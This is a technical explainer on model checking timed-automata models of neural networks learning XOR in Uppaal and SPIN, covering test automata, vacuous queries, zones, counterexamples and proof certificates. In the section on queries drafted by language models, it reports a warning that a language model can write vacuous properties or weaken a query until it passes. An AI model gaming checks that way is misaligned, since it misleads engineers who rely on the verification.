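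A simplified learning network could behave in the same way. In q0, the network answers (1, 0) correctly, and Environment may repeat that pattern indefinitely. In q1, Environment presents (0, 0) for the first time and the network gets it wrong. Suppose one correction is enough for the network to answer everything correctly from then on. The linear formula holds even if Environment never presents (0, 0). The branching formula fails because Environment can delay (0, 0) indefinitely, and a wrong answer remains possible until the network has seen it. If the modeller requires Environment to present (0, 0) after a limited number of repetitions, the system can no longer stay in q0 for ever, and both formulas hold.

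The branching formula is stronger than the linear one, since a path that reaches a point where success is guaranteed succeeds from then on. If Environment presents the patterns in a fixed order and nothing else affects the answers, every path has the same successes and failures, and the two formulas agree. They can differ when Environment can choose which pattern to present. An engineer who wants a point after which no sequence of patterns can cause a wrong answer needs the branching formula. SPIN, which Su and colleagues used for learning algorithms, can express the linear formula directly.

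### Queries that give the wrong impression

A query that Uppaal accepts may still not mean what the modeller intended. The definition of success can cause this problem because the target and the output change at different times. Suppose a fully trained network gives 0.9 for (1, 0) and 0.1 for (0, 0). At time 100, Environment replaces (1, 0) with (0, 0). The target changes from 1 to 0 immediately, but each of the two layers takes 5 time units to calculate, so the output stays at 0.9 until time 110. Success is false for those 10 units, and any requirement that success hold for ever would therefore fail, although the network answers every pattern correctly.

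An old output can also make a network look better than it is. If Environment replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1), the target remains 1, and the previous output still counts as a success before the network has processed the new pattern. If the variables for target and output both start at 0, success holds in the initial state, before any neuron has acted, and this is enough to make both `E<> success` and `A<> success` true.

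The modeller can avoid this by evaluating success only when a new answer arrives. Environment could pass through a committed location, Check, each time it receives an output. Queries can refer to such a location even though no time passes there. For a network that has finished training, the query would be

`A[] (Env.Check imply success)`.

This solves the timing problem, but the query also holds if Environment never reaches Check, because an implication is true whenever its premise is false. Suppose the counter in H1 mistakenly waits for three messages when only two can arrive. Then H1 never leaves Input, O1 never receives all its inputs, and Environment never receives an answer. The query holds even though the network produces no output, a result called vacuous.

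`A[] not deadlock` would reveal the mistake only if every automaton were stuck. The modeller should therefore also check `E<> Env.Check`, which fails here. The same precaution applies to leads-to queries, because a path on which the premise never occurs satisfies them automatically.

A query can also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with the requirement. De Maria and colleagues check that a spiking neuron never fires twice within T + τ, where T is the time it spends collecting input and τ is its rest period. Their formula corresponds to

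`A[] (Out.Spike imply Out.s >= T + tau)`.

Suppose T is 5 and τ is 3. The neuron may first fire at time 5, when the clock s has reached only 5. The query requires 8, so it fails, even though there is no earlier spike to measure from. De Maria and colleagues prevent this by delaying the first input by T + τ.

### Queries drafted by language models

Modellers can now ask a language model to write their queries. *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of Uppaal for this purpose, developed at Aalborg University. The user states a requirement in ordinary language, the language model proposes automata and queries, and Uppaal checks them. Dolog and colleagues warn that a language model can write a vacuous property or weaken a query until it passes. Uppaal's exhaustive search does not catch either problem, because it checks the query as written.

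As a safeguard, they trust a property only after it has failed on a deliberately faulty version of the model. One of their seven case studies concerns a conveyor belt that has to push black boxes off and let red ones continue to the end. Claude, the language model used in all seven, turned this into a query requiring every box to be in the right place whenever the system is in a deadlock, which here means that all movement has finished. The original controller had a single timer, which a second black box could reset before the first had reached the piston. The queries held after Claude gave each black box its own timer and failed when the single timer was restored, which showed that they were not vacuous.

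In another case study, a query failed for an unintended reason. Fischer's protocol prevents several processes from using a shared resource at the same time. The query required every process that requests access to obtain it eventually. It failed at first because a process that had won the competition for access could wait for ever, much like a neuron that postpones its message on an ordinary channel. Claude had to change the model before Uppaal found the intended problem, in which a process keeps trying but never gets access. Claude also predicted that removing a particular invariant would let two processes use the resource at once. Uppaal showed that it would not, although the change did make a deadlock possible.

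Dolog and colleagues rate the models and queries very highly, but they do not measure how often a drafted query matches the user's requirement. Each case study was a single session, and they describe their conclusions as "our judgements rather than measurements". They give no error rate for queries about learning or spikes, because none of the cases involved a neural network.

Setting the learning rate to 0 applies the deliberate fault to the XOR network. The weights then stay at 0.2, and the network always gives the wrong output for (0, 0). If Environment keeps presenting all four patterns, a correct test of stability must fail. `E<> success` still holds, because the network gives the correct output for (1, 0) without any training.

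## How was a small network shown to learn XOR before a deadline?

The Kent group's first experiment came from a problem in control engineering. Some controllers for aircraft, spacecraft and robots contain a neural network that keeps learning while the machine runs, so that it can adapt to sudden changes. In 2005 Su and colleagues pointed out that a machine may pass a critical point after which no adaptation can bring it back under control. The network therefore has to finish learning before a deadline, and further training must not undo what it has learned. Engineers could already verify networks that had finished training, or monitor a network as it learned, but the group wanted to guarantee both requirements at the design stage. They tried this on the five-neuron XOR network.

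### The settings and the first query

As already described, the model had a learning rate of 0.05, random starting weights around 0.2 and a calculation time of 5 units. The deadline of 5,000 units was also arbitrary.

The first query was `A[] not deadlock`, and Uppaal reported that the model satisfied it for the XOR training patterns. This means that from every reachable state, some automaton can still move, either at once or after a wait. It does not show that the network learns. A network with a learning rate of 0 would also satisfy the query, because its neurons would keep exchanging messages without ever changing a weight.

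### The test automaton

The second requirement was stability with a time limit, which the group wrote as

∀◊≤5000 ∀□ success

On every path, the network must reach a state within 5,000 units from which success holds for ever, whatever happens next. Uppaal does not accept this nested formula as a query. The group therefore added Tester, a test automaton with three locations and a clock t that starts at 0:

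```
Start  --- t == 5000 --->  Deadline  --- not success --->  Fail
(invariant: t <= 5000)
```

The guard and the invariant together make Tester leave Start when its clock reads exactly 5,000. It can then stay in Deadline for any length of time while Environment keeps presenting patterns and the network keeps training. From Deadline, Tester can move to Fail whenever success is false. This move is optional, but the model checker explores every possible move, so Fail is reachable if success is false even once while Tester is in Deadline.

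Tester needs its own clock, although the group's diagram uses the name t for both Tester's clock and the neuron's. If Tester shared H1's clock, H1 would reset it in every cycle, so the clock might never reach 5,000 and Tester would then stay in Start.

The query that replaces the requirement is

`A[] not Tester.Fail`

The model also satisfied this query in Uppaal. The group concluded that the network was guaranteed to learn XOR by the deadline and that its learning would eventually stabilize.

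### Why the query can replace the requirement

The group did not publish a proof that the query and the requirement are equivalent, but a proof takes only a few steps, assuming that time passes 5,000 on every path.

Suppose first that the requirement holds but some path takes Tester to Fail. Success must then have been false on this path while Tester was in Deadline, at time 5,000 or later. But because the requirement holds, the path reached a state by time 5,000 from which success holds forever. This is a contradiction, so no path leads to Fail.

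Now suppose that no path leads to Fail. On any path, time eventually exceeds 5,000, so Tester must enter Deadline at exactly 5,000. If success were false at any point on any continuation from that state, Tester could move to Fail. Success therefore holds throughout every continuation, so the path has reached the required state in time.

The first half of the proof has a small gap at time 5,000, because several moves can take place without any time passing. If the network gives its last wrong answer and then a correct one, both at 5,000, the requirement holds, but Tester may already have moved to Fail. The query is slightly stricter than the requirement in this one case.

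The deadline is what makes the nested formula unnecessary. Without it, the model checker would have to find a point on each path from which success is permanent. With it, the model checker only has to examine the states from 5,000 onwards. A modeller could even do without Tester's locations and use its clock in an ordinary query:

`A[] (t >= 5000 imply success)`

The method can confirm stability without a time limit, but it cannot rule it out. A satisfied query shows that the network has settled by 5,000, though a network that fails the query may still settle later, say at 6,000.

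### When time cannot reach the deadline

Only the second half of the proof uses the assumption about time. If time never passes 5,000 on a path, Tester may never leave Start, and it then cannot reach Fail however badly the network performs.

If a modeller sets the calculation time to 0 and makes all channels urgent, the neurons calculate and exchange messages endlessly at time 0, because at every moment either a message is ready or a neuron has to leave Middle at once. Tester's clock stays at 0, so the query `A[] not Tester.Fail` holds even with a learning rate of 0. The query `A[] not deadlock` also holds, because there is always another message to send.

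Another mistake would be to give Middle the invariant t ≤ 5 when the guard for leaving it requires t = 6. Time then stops when the first neuron has been in Middle for 5 units. Fail is again unreachable, but this time `A[] not deadlock` does not hold, which reveals the mistake.

The query `A<> Tester.Deadline` detects both mistakes, because it requires every path to reach the deadline. The group did not report running it. The model's settings make the first mistake unlikely, since a neuron that needs 5 time units for each calculation cannot cycle endlessly in a finite time. The absence of deadlocks rules out the second. The assumption therefore holds for the published model, unless Environment can make endless moves without waiting for the neurons.

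### Conditions that the published diagram does not show

The published diagram does not mark the channels as urgent. Under the rules of timed automata, a neuron could therefore delay its message indefinitely, a possibility the group did not discuss.

In one run that would then be possible, the input neurons send nothing for 5,000 time units, so the network does not train and all weights keep their starting values. Tester moves to Deadline at 5,000. The neurons then begin to exchange messages, and Environment presents (0, 0). The untrained network answers wrongly, and Tester moves to Fail.

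Uppaal found no run that reaches Fail, so the model it checked cannot have allowed this run. The reported result therefore requires that neurons be unable to delay communication, for example because they use urgent channels. The deadlock query would not have revealed the problem, because a neuron that delays a message can still send it later.

Giving the message channels a high priority would not have been enough to make neurons send at once. Priorities determine which of several possible moves may go first, but according to *Priorities*, a page of UPPAAL's documentation, the length of a delay is not fixed unless the channels are urgent. An invariant on Output could force a neuron to send at once, but it would stop time if the receiver were still calculating, which is the same fault as in the model with the wrong guard.

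By the same reasoning, Environment must have presented all four patterns before the deadline, probably in a fixed rotation. If it could present any pattern at any time, it could present (1, 0) until the deadline and (0, 0) for the first time afterwards. Training on (1, 0) alone pushes the output up, so the network would give the wrong output for (0, 0) and Tester would reach Fail.

The model must also have avoided comparing a new target with an old output, because one such mismatch after the deadline would let Tester move to Fail.

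### How much training fits into 5,000 units

The group did not report how many times the network received each pattern before the deadline, but we can estimate it from the settings. If each of the three layers takes 5 time units and Environment waits for the output before presenting the next pattern, one presentation takes 15 time units. About 333 presentations then fit before the deadline, or about 83 rounds of the four patterns.

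Other readings of the model give higher figures. The input neurons may pass on the pattern without a delay, as in the earlier forward pass. The layers could also work on different patterns at the same time, so that a new pattern enters every 5 units.

| Assumption | Units per pattern | Presentations by 5,000 | Rounds of four patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer takes 5 units | 15 | about 333 | 83 |
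| Input neurons cause no delay | 10 | 500 | 125 |
| Layers work on successive patterns at once | 5 | about 1,000 | 250 |

The group says backpropagation often needs hundreds or thousands of presentations, so a total of 333 is at the low end. The learning rate of 0.05 also makes each correction small.

The network with all weights at 0.2 gives an idea of how slow the learning would be. During the first round, the four patterns change the weight from H1 to O1 by roughly these amounts, if the other weights stay the same:

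| Pattern | Change in the weight |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.0034 |
| (1, 0) | +0.0030 |
| (0, 1) | +0.0030 |
| (1, 1) | −0.0041 |

The changes almost cancel, so the weight falls by only about 0.0015 per round. The fall slows as the outputs approach 0.5, to about 0.0007 per round when the weight is 0.1. The weight would be about 0.11 after 83 rounds and about 0.03 after 250.

That is not enough to learn XOR. For (0, 0), both hidden neurons have an activation of 0.5 regardless of their weights, so O1's net input is half the sum of its two incoming weights. The output can fall below 0.5 only if this sum becomes negative. After 83 rounds the output would still be about 0.527. Small random differences between the starting weights would change little, because the output for (0, 0) depends only on their sum.

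This estimate uses a sigmoid with a gain of 1, no biases and the standard formulas for the error. Under those assumptions, the network would still give the wrong output for (0, 0) at the deadline, and Tester would reach Fail. The verdict therefore does not follow from the published settings and the standard formulas alone. The group may have used a steeper sigmoid, biases or another way of calculating the error without reporting it. Fail may also have been unreachable because of a fault in the model, not because the network had learned. The published description is too brief to show which explanation is right, so anyone who wanted to rely on the result would first have to rebuild the model.

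### What the result covers

As reported, the result applies to one network with five neurons, one task and the starting weights the group put into the model. The group did not say how many random settings it checked in 2005. Even if each of the six weights could start only at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, there would be 3⁶ = 729 settings, and a satisfied query for one of them would not cover the other 728.

Model checking has less of an advantage over simulation for this model than one might expect, given that the group considered most of its results hard to establish by simulation. If neurons cannot delay messages, Environment rotates the patterns, and the weights start from one setting, every path gives the same answers at the same times. The paths differ only in the order in which messages arrive within an instant. A single simulation could then give the same verdict as model checking if it continued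 past the deadline until the whole network, including its weights, returned to an earlier state.

Uppaal also needs such a repetition to confirm that success lasts forever, since training continues after the deadline. Whole-number weights make this possible because they can take only a limited number of values and stop changing once every correction is smaller than one unit. With exact real numbers, the corrections would keep shrinking without ever reaching 0.

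The group called the XOR check a preliminary assessment of the approach and left realistic applications to future work. It believed the approach could offer insight into neural controllers, and Su and colleagues discussed the practical implications for such controllers again in 2014. However, the 2005 model contains no machine to control. Its Environment presents four fixed patterns with known targets, whereas a controller's outputs affect its next inputs.

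The abstract of Su and colleagues' January 2006 technical report mentions no further runs and gives no learning rate, starting weights or deadline. The group's later study of XOR learning with SPIN covered a range of starting weights.

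## What does the model checker return, and when does it come with evidence?

A model checker answers a query yes or no, and in two cases it also returns a run as evidence. A witness is a run that shows why an "exists" query holds, and a counterexample is a run that shows why a "for all" query fails. A "for all" query that holds and an "exists" query that fails come with no run. The Kent group's two queries about the XOR network, `A[] not deadlock` and `A[] not Tester.Fail`, were "for all" queries that held, so the group had no run to examine.

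### Which answers come with a run

For `E<> p`, the answer is yes if p holds in at least one reachable state, and the run that leads there is the evidence. According to UPPAAL's documentation, the tool has to inspect the entire state space to answer no, because no single run could show that p is false in every reachable state. For `A[] p`, a run to one reachable state where p is false is enough evidence for a no, and a yes requires the full search.

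| Query | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| `E<> p` | a run to a state where p holds | no run |
| `E[] p` | a run on which p always holds | no run |
| `A[] p` | no run | a run to a state where p is false |
| `A<> p` | no run | a run on which p never holds |
| `p --> q` | no run | a run that reaches p and then avoids q for ever |

When the model checker answers yes without returning a run, the modeller can add an "exists" query to see how the model behaves. For the XOR network, `E<> Tester.Deadline` would return a run up to the deadline, including the weights along the way. That run would illustrate the training but prove nothing about other runs.

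### One message and one neuron

A model with two automata, an environment and a neuron, is small enough to check by hand. The environment sends one message when its clock x is between 2 and 4. The neuron takes exactly 5 time units to calculate, measured on its own clock t, and then passes through Output without delay.

```
Env:     Idle (x <= 4)    --- x >= 2, send! --->    Sent

Neuron:  Input            --- send?, t := 0 --->    Middle
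         Middle (t <= 5)  --- t == 5 --->           Output
         Output (committed)  --->                   Rest
```

Neither automaton resets x, so x also shows the total time.

| Question | Query | Answer | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the neuron enter Output before x = 8? | `E<> (Neuron.Output && x < 8)` | yes | send at 2, output at 7 |
| Does it always enter Output by x = 8? | `A<> (Neuron.Output && x <= 8)` | no | send at 4, output at 9 |
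| Does it always enter Output by x = 9? | `A<> (Neuron.Output && x <= 9)` | yes | none |

The message can leave at any real-numbered time between 2 and 4, so the model checker cannot try the times one by one. It handles them together as a zone. Wimmer, Herbreteau and van de Pol (2020), in *Certifying Emptiness of Timed Büchi Automata*, define a zone as a set of clock values that satisfies bounds on single clocks and on differences between two clocks. A symbolic state combines a zone with the locations of all automata and the values of all variables. This model has four of them:

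| Env | Neuron | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Input | x = t, 0 ≤ x ≤ 4 |
| Sent | Middle | 0 ≤ t ≤ 5, 2 ≤ x − t ≤ 4 |
| Sent | Output | t = 5, 7 ≤ x ≤ 9 |
| Sent | Rest | t ≥ 5, 2 ≤ x − t ≤ 4 |

In the first row, both clocks start at 0 and advance together until the invariant stops them at 4. The message resets t when x is between 2 and 4. Both clocks advance at the same rate, so x stays 2 to 4 units ahead of t while the neuron is in Middle. When t reaches 5, x must be between 7 and 9.

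The second row needs the bound on the difference because the separate ranges alone, t from 0 to 5 and x from 2 to 9, would allow t = 5 with x = 2. The neuron would then appear able to produce its output at time 2, before it had calculated anything.

All three answers follow from the third row. Some of its x values are below 8, so the first answer is yes. Others are above 8, so the second is no. None exceeds 9, and the invariants force every path through Output, so the third is yes. The queries `inf{Neuron.Output}: x` and `sup{Neuron.Output}: x` would return the two bounds, 7 and 9, directly.

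### How the search works and why it ends

The model checker keeps one list of symbolic states to explore, which at first holds only the initial state, and another of states it has already seen. At each step, it takes a state from the first list and compares it with those in the second. If one of them has the same locations and variable values and a zone that contains the new state's zone, the model checker drops the new state. Otherwise, it adds the new state to the second list and its successors to the first. The search ends when the model checker finds the target state or has no states left to explore.

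For the tutorial's lamp, Alur and Dill's grouping of clock values gave up to 36 cases, while zones give three, one for each location, each with y ≥ 0. A slow second press also leads to off with y ≥ 5, but the zone y ≥ 0 already includes those values. Wimmer and colleagues say that tools do not use Alur and Dill's construction in practice because it becomes enormous even for rather simple automata.

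The locations and the values of bounded variables are finite in number, but the zones may not be. In the XOR model, the neurons reset their clocks in every cycle, but Tester never resets its own. The difference between its clock and theirs therefore grows, and each cycle produces a new zone. However, the model never compares Tester's clock with a number larger than 5,000, so once the clock passes 5,000, its exact value does not affect later moves. The tool can then replace the zones with a larger one that has no upper limit.

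UPPAAL's *Options Menu* calls this technique extrapolation. The tool chooses the version that merges the most clock values without affecting the answer, and it merges fewer values for liveness and deadlock queries than for ordinary reachability. Without extrapolation, the search may never end.

The modeller can also choose the order of the search. Breadth-first search, which explores all states one move away before those two moves away, is usually the most efficient when the tool has to search every state. If the modeller expects a run to exist, the recommended order in UPPAAL is depth-first, usually with random choices between branches, which follows one path as far as possible and may find the run early. The choice of order for the XOR network therefore depends on whether the modeller expects it to meet its deadline.

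### Paths that avoid the wanted event

To disprove `A<> p`, the model checker searches for a path on which p never holds, so it can stop exploring a path once p holds. The path it finds may loop, deadlock or wait forever.

In the run for the second question, the neuron enters Output at 9, which is too late, and then moves to Rest, where it can wait indefinitely. If the modeller removed the invariant x ≤ 4 from Idle, the environment could wait for ever without sending its message, so a counterexample would need no moves.

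Dolog and colleagues found both waiting and looping counterexamples when they checked Fischer's protocol. The run in which a process waits forever stopped after 4 steps. The run in which a process keeps trying without success had 15 steps and ended in a loop.

A looping counterexample has a first part that happens once and a second part that repeats. UPPAAL's documentation gives an example with the query `P.Fault --> P.Recover`. After the first fault, the automaton can only recover. Leaving Recover sets a variable that also lets the automaton go from Fault to a location called Workaround. After the next fault, it can alternate between Fault and Workaround forever, so the run that disproves the query contains a successful recovery before the loop. UPPAAL's simulator marks the looping steps in red.

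A loop closes only when all variables, including the weights of a learning network, return to earlier values. Extrapolation makes the number of symbolic states finite, so every endless path must eventually repeat a state, and a search for loops can find all such paths.

A search for loops cannot drop states as freely as a search for a single state. Suppose a neuron starts in Input with a clock x that nothing resets. It can fire only while x ≤ 1 and returns to Input once x ≥ 2, so it can fire at most once. Its first zone in Input is x ≥ 0 and its second is x ≥ 2. The first zone includes the second, but if the model checker treated the second as a return to the first, the neuron would appear to fire for ever. Wimmer and colleagues describe the same kind of false loop and explain that algorithms for liveness can merge states only where merging cannot create one.

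### Reading a run

A run is a list of states with the waits and moves between them. For the first question about the neuron, it reads as follows:

| Step | Env | Neuron | x | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | Idle | Input | 0 | 0 |
| wait 2 | Idle | Input | 2 | 2 |
| send | Sent | Middle | 2 | 0 |
| wait 5 | Sent | Middle | 7 | 5 |
| finish the calculation | Sent | Output | 7 | 5 |

Uppaal's exhaustive engine returns a symbolic run, with zones instead of single clock values, so one result can represent many runs. The modeller can work backwards to find suitable times. For example, if the neuron is in Output with t = 5 and x > 8, the message must have left after x = 3. The run with a message at 4 fits, as would one with a message at 3.5.

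Uppaal generates runs only if the modeller switches this on. The modeller can choose any run, the shortest run (fewest moves) or the fastest run (smallest total delay). Suppose a signal can reach an output neuron through one neuron that takes 10 time units or through two that take 3 each. The shortest run uses the single neuron, while the fastest uses the other two and takes 6 units. UPPAAL advises against depth-first search for finding the shortest or fastest run. Generating runs also limits the tool to one query at a time and turns off symmetry reduction, which saves work by treating interchangeable automata alike.

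Even the shortest run can be long. In the XOR model, one presentation of a pattern takes about 14 moves, counting one for each of the two messages from Environment, the six messages between neurons and the final answer, and one for each of the five neurons leaving Middle. A run to Fail with 333 presentations before the deadline would have more than 4,600 moves. The modeller could record the target, the output and the weights once per presentation instead of reading every step.

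A counterexample does not by itself show what is wrong. In the run where the message leaves at 4 and the output comes at 9, there are at least three possibilities:

- If the real input can arrive at 4 and the output really has to come by 8, the neuron is too slow. The fault is in the network.
- If the real sensor always sends by 3, the invariant in Idle allows a run that cannot happen. The fault is in the encoding.
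- If the output has to come within 8 units of the message, the formula measures from the wrong moment. It should use t, which is only 5 when the output comes, instead of x.

The modeller can tell these cases apart by comparing each wait and value in the run with the real network, and then comparing the outcome with the original requirement. Changing the network's weights makes sense only in the first case.

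Sometimes a few more queries locate the fault faster than a run does. Claude used them to find the timer fault in Dolog and colleagues' conveyor-belt model without requesting a run. One query showed that the first black box never reached the end of the belt while the second was still waiting to start. Another showed that the first could reach the end if the second had been pushed off, which pointed to interference by the second box.

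### Answers that are neither yes nor no

UPPAAL marks a query green if it holds, red if it fails and grey if its truth is unknown. UPPAAL's *Verifying Requirements* also lists the answer "maybe satisfied", which can occur when the modeller selects an approximate search.

An under-approximation explores only part of the state space. Uppaal saves memory by recording states in a table where two different states can share an entry, in which case it treats the second as already visited. Any run it finds is real, but it may miss others, so failing to find a run to Fail does not show that Fail is unreachable.

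An over-approximation adds clock values that cannot occur. Suppose a neuron can reach a location with clock x between 2 and 3, or between 6 and 7. Uppaal's approximation combines the two zones into one from 2 to 7, so x = 5 looks possible. If this larger set contains no bad state, neither does the model. But if the checker returns a run to a bad state, the model may not actually allow that run. Stopwatches, which are clocks that the model can halt, lead to the same uncertainty even in the normal search mode.

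The search can also run out of time or memory and return no verdict. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, tried to show that planning problems had no solution, which corresponds to a no for an `E<>` query and so requires a complete search. With a limit of 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory for each problem, Uppaal proved 66 of 397 problems unsolvable and ran out of time on 330.

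Checking Dolog and colleagues' belt model with five black boxes exceeded the time limit. After Claude rewrote the model to allow symmetry reduction, the check took 3 seconds. But Uppaal turns this reduction off when it generates a run, so a modeller who needs a counterexample from such a model may exceed the time limit again.

Uppaal's statistical mode returns an estimated probability with a confidence interval instead of a verdict. It computes the interval with the Clopper-Pearson method, which is conservative, so at a 95% confidence level the interval contains the true probability in at least 95% of cases.

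To use this mode on the small model, the modeller would have to make `send` a broadcast channel. Uppaal would then choose the sending time uniformly between 2 and 4 by default. The output comes by 8 if the message leaves by 3, which happens with probability 0.5. If this happened in 500 of 1,000 runs, the 95% interval for the probability would be about 0.47 to 0.53. All 1,000 runs would produce an output by 9, so the interval for that probability would be about 0.996 to 1. The exhaustive search shows that a later output is impossible, but the interval from the simulations still includes a rate of up to about one in 270 runs. The 0.5 probability depends on the uniform choice, which was not part of the original question.

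The difference between random simulation and exhaustive search matters when failures are rare. Dolog and colleagues also studied a communication network that sends data in fixed time slots. With one setting, a message missed its deadline in only 3 of 2,000 random runs, but exhaustive search found the failure in half a second. In another check, Claude predicted a failure probability of 1/64, or about 0.016, but the simulations gave an interval from 0.027 to 0.038. Exhaustive queries then found a second failing case among the 64, which raised the figure to 2/64, or about 0.031.

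### Checking a yes without a run

An engineer can replay a counterexample to check that the model allows each step. A yes to a safety query comes with nothing to replay, so the engineer has to trust the model checker, which may have a bug that appears only in rare cases. *Random Generation of Small Quantitative Automata for Algorithm Debugging* (2026) describes a test that runs different algorithms on the same small random automata and looks for disagreements. The test found bugs in algorithms under development that the standard benchmarks had not revealed.

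One solution is to prove the model checker correct. Wimmer's *Munta* (2025) is a model checker for timed automata that was proved correct in Isabelle, the proof assistant that Attala and colleagues also use. The 2025 version is in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of Isabelle-checked proofs. But Munta is much slower than Uppaal on large models. On a benchmark with six automata, based on a protocol for sharing a network cable, Uppaal took about 2 seconds and an earlier version of Munta took 69.

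The alternative is to let a fast, unproved program do the search and have a program that has been proved correct check the result. Wimmer and von Mutius, in *Towards Practical Verification of Reachability Checking for Timed Automata*, use the list of explored states as a certificate that a bad state is unreachable. The checker must confirm that the list includes the initial state, that every move from a listed state leads to values that the list also includes, and that no listed state is bad. If all three hold, a path from the initial state can never leave the list, so it can never reach a bad state.

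The four symbolic states of the small model form such a certificate for `A[] (Neuron.Output imply x <= 9)`. If a faulty program had left out the row for Output, the checker would reject the certificate because the neuron's move from Middle leads outside the list. The check does not depend on how the program chose its zones. A zone may be larger than necessary, as long as it adds no bad state and the list still includes every state that follows from it.

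On the six-automata benchmark, the search and the certificate check together took about 15 seconds, which was faster than Munta but slower than Uppaal. The certificates came from a search program written for the purpose, because Uppaal did not supply them. Uppaal's current options menu has settings for runs but none for certificates of this kind.

For liveness, the certificate must also rule out forbidden loops. Wimmer and colleagues construct a model in which a violation is a path that passes through marked states infinitely often, and they assign a whole number to every symbolic state. The number can never rise along a move, and it must fall whenever a path leaves a marked state. A loop through a marked state is therefore impossible, because the number would fall and could not rise back to its starting value. Their checker confirmed a certificate with 195,858 zones in about 222 seconds.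 It also rejected two of the six certificates from a search method that merges zones, which can create false loops. A rejected certificate is an invalid proof, but the original answer may still be correct.

*Munta Certificate Checker*, another entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, contains the current checker for both reachability and liveness. Wang and Abdulaziz use the reachability part in their planning system. They also proved that their translation from planning problems into timed automata is correct, so that a certificate about the automata also applies to the planning problem. Their system proved 75 of the 397 problems unsolvable and Uppaal proved 66, although Uppaal used a different translation. Users don't have to trust the search program, but they still have to trust Isabelle, the compiler and the unverified software that reads and prepares the problem.

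A certificate applies only to the model and query as written. The faulty XOR model, in which time stops before the deadline, would have a correct certificate even though the network had learned nothing.

The XOR model would also need rewriting before this checker could handle it, and that could change the arithmetic. Munta rounds division down, so −5 / 3 is −2, whereas a C-like language that drops the remainder gives −1. The neurons divide every scaled net input by 1,000, so the results for negative inputs could differ by one unit between the two versions. These differences could add up in the weights during training. A certificate for the rewritten model therefore might not support the verdict on the original.

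## What did model checking find about learning algorithms and a model of visual attention?

The 2005 check covered one way of learning XOR. The Kent group then used SPIN to compare three ways, because the group suspected that a network using one of them could lose what it had learned. Bowman and Su summarised this study in 2011. Su and colleagues published it in full in 2014, with a second case study, on visual attention.

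The brain has many feedback connections, and mathematical analysis can rarely show that a network with such connections will settle down. Bowman and Su expect such analysis to fail in many cases unless the analyst makes gross simplifications, and they wanted to know whether a model checker could do better.

### Errors that travel as activation

Backpropagation is hard to reconcile with biology because the error signal would have to travel backwards, from the receiving neuron across the synapse and along the sending neuron's axon. Researchers have not found signals that do this, except in special pathways such as some in the cerebellum.

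Generalised Recirculation (GeneRec), which Bowman and Su take from a textbook by O'Reilly and Munakata (2000), avoids the problem. The output neurons have ordinary connections back to the hidden neurons, and the error reaches the hidden layer as a change in activation. In the standard form of the algorithm, the network processes each pattern twice. In the first phase it produces its own output. In the second, the output neurons are held at the target values, and the hidden neurons respond to the target through the feedback. Each weight then changes by

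wᵢₖ := wᵢₖ + ε (aₖ⁺ − aₖ⁻) aᵢ⁻

where the minus sign marks an activation from the first phase and the plus sign one from the second.

In the XOR network with all weights at 0.2, a gain of 1, no biases, and added feedback connections of 0.2 from O1 to both hidden neurons, the first phase for the pattern (1, 0) settles with O1 at about 0.557 and H1 at 0.577. In the second phase, O1 is held at 1, which raises H1 to σ(0.2 + 0.2), or 0.599. The weight from I1 to H1 therefore rises by 0.05 × 0.0214 × 1, or about 0.0011. This is about four times the 0.00027 increase from backpropagation in the network without feedback, mainly because GeneRec's rule leaves out the slope of O1's sigmoid, which is about 0.25 here.

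The difference between H1's two activations is used to approximate the error that backpropagation would calculate. The approximation is good only if H1's sigmoid is close to a straight line between the two values. The feedback used to correct the network's answers also affects those answers.

Bowman and Su had two reasons to be suspicious of GeneRec. It relies on feedback activation, so it may not converge, and their own experience suggested that it sometimes didn't. It also seemed to forget patterns while it was still being trained on them. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks, including those trained with backpropagation, forget old patterns when they are trained on new ones.

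### Three requirements on training

The group built three models. BP is ordinary backpropagation in a feedforward network. BPRec adds recurrent connections but still calculates errors separately from activations. GeneRec also has recurrent connections and uses them to carry the error. BPRec serves as a control because a fault caused by recurrent connections alone should appear there too.

All three use the later neuron automaton, with a different rule at Learn. The group checked three linear-time formulas on each:

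- Stability, ◊□ success: from some point on, every answer is right.
- Recurrence, □◊ success: at every point, a right answer is still to come.
- Eventuality, ◊ success: there is at least one right answer.

Four sequences of answers show how they differ.

| Answers along the path | Stability | Recurrence | Eventuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, right, right, right, … | yes | yes | yes |
| right, wrong, right, wrong, … | no | yes | yes |
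| right, wrong, wrong, wrong, … | no | no | yes |
| wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong, … | no | no | no |

Stability implies recurrence. For example, if every answer after the hundredth is right, then at any point in training there is a right answer still to come. Recurrence implies eventuality because a right answer must follow every point in training, including the start. The second and third rows show that neither implication works in reverse.

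This linear-time form of stability is weaker than the branching formula of 2005 if the environment can choose between patterns.

### The results

For each algorithm, the group drew starting weights at random from five ranges between 0 and 1 and checked every setting it drew. Each percentage is the share of those settings for which the requirement held. The sigmoid's gain was 50. BP and BPRec each had the same score on all three requirements, so each has only one column.

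| Initial weights | BP, all three | BPRec, all three | GeneRec, stability | GeneRec, recurrence and eventuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 100% | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8–1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Su and colleagues conclude that GeneRec is less stable than BP, which is true for weights up to 0.6. Above 0.6 neither algorithm is stable, and BP does worse overall because it fails even eventuality, while GeneRec still produces right answers. On this evidence, there is no reason to prefer BP when training has to start from large weights.

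The comparison with BPRec is more informative because BPRec also has recurrent connections but is stable in every range. Recurrent connections are therefore not enough to cause GeneRec's failures. The more likely cause is the way GeneRec obtains its error, though the two algorithms may differ in other ways.

Bowman and Su do not report how many settings each percentage is based on. A score of 17% could come from as few as six settings, with one stable. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the true share would then be 0.4% to 64%, compared with about 10% to 26% for 17 stable settings out of 100. A score of 100% is compatible with a true share as low as 54% if it came from six settings, or 96% if it came from 100. The difference between GeneRec and the other two algorithms is still hard to attribute to chance, because it appears in several ranges.

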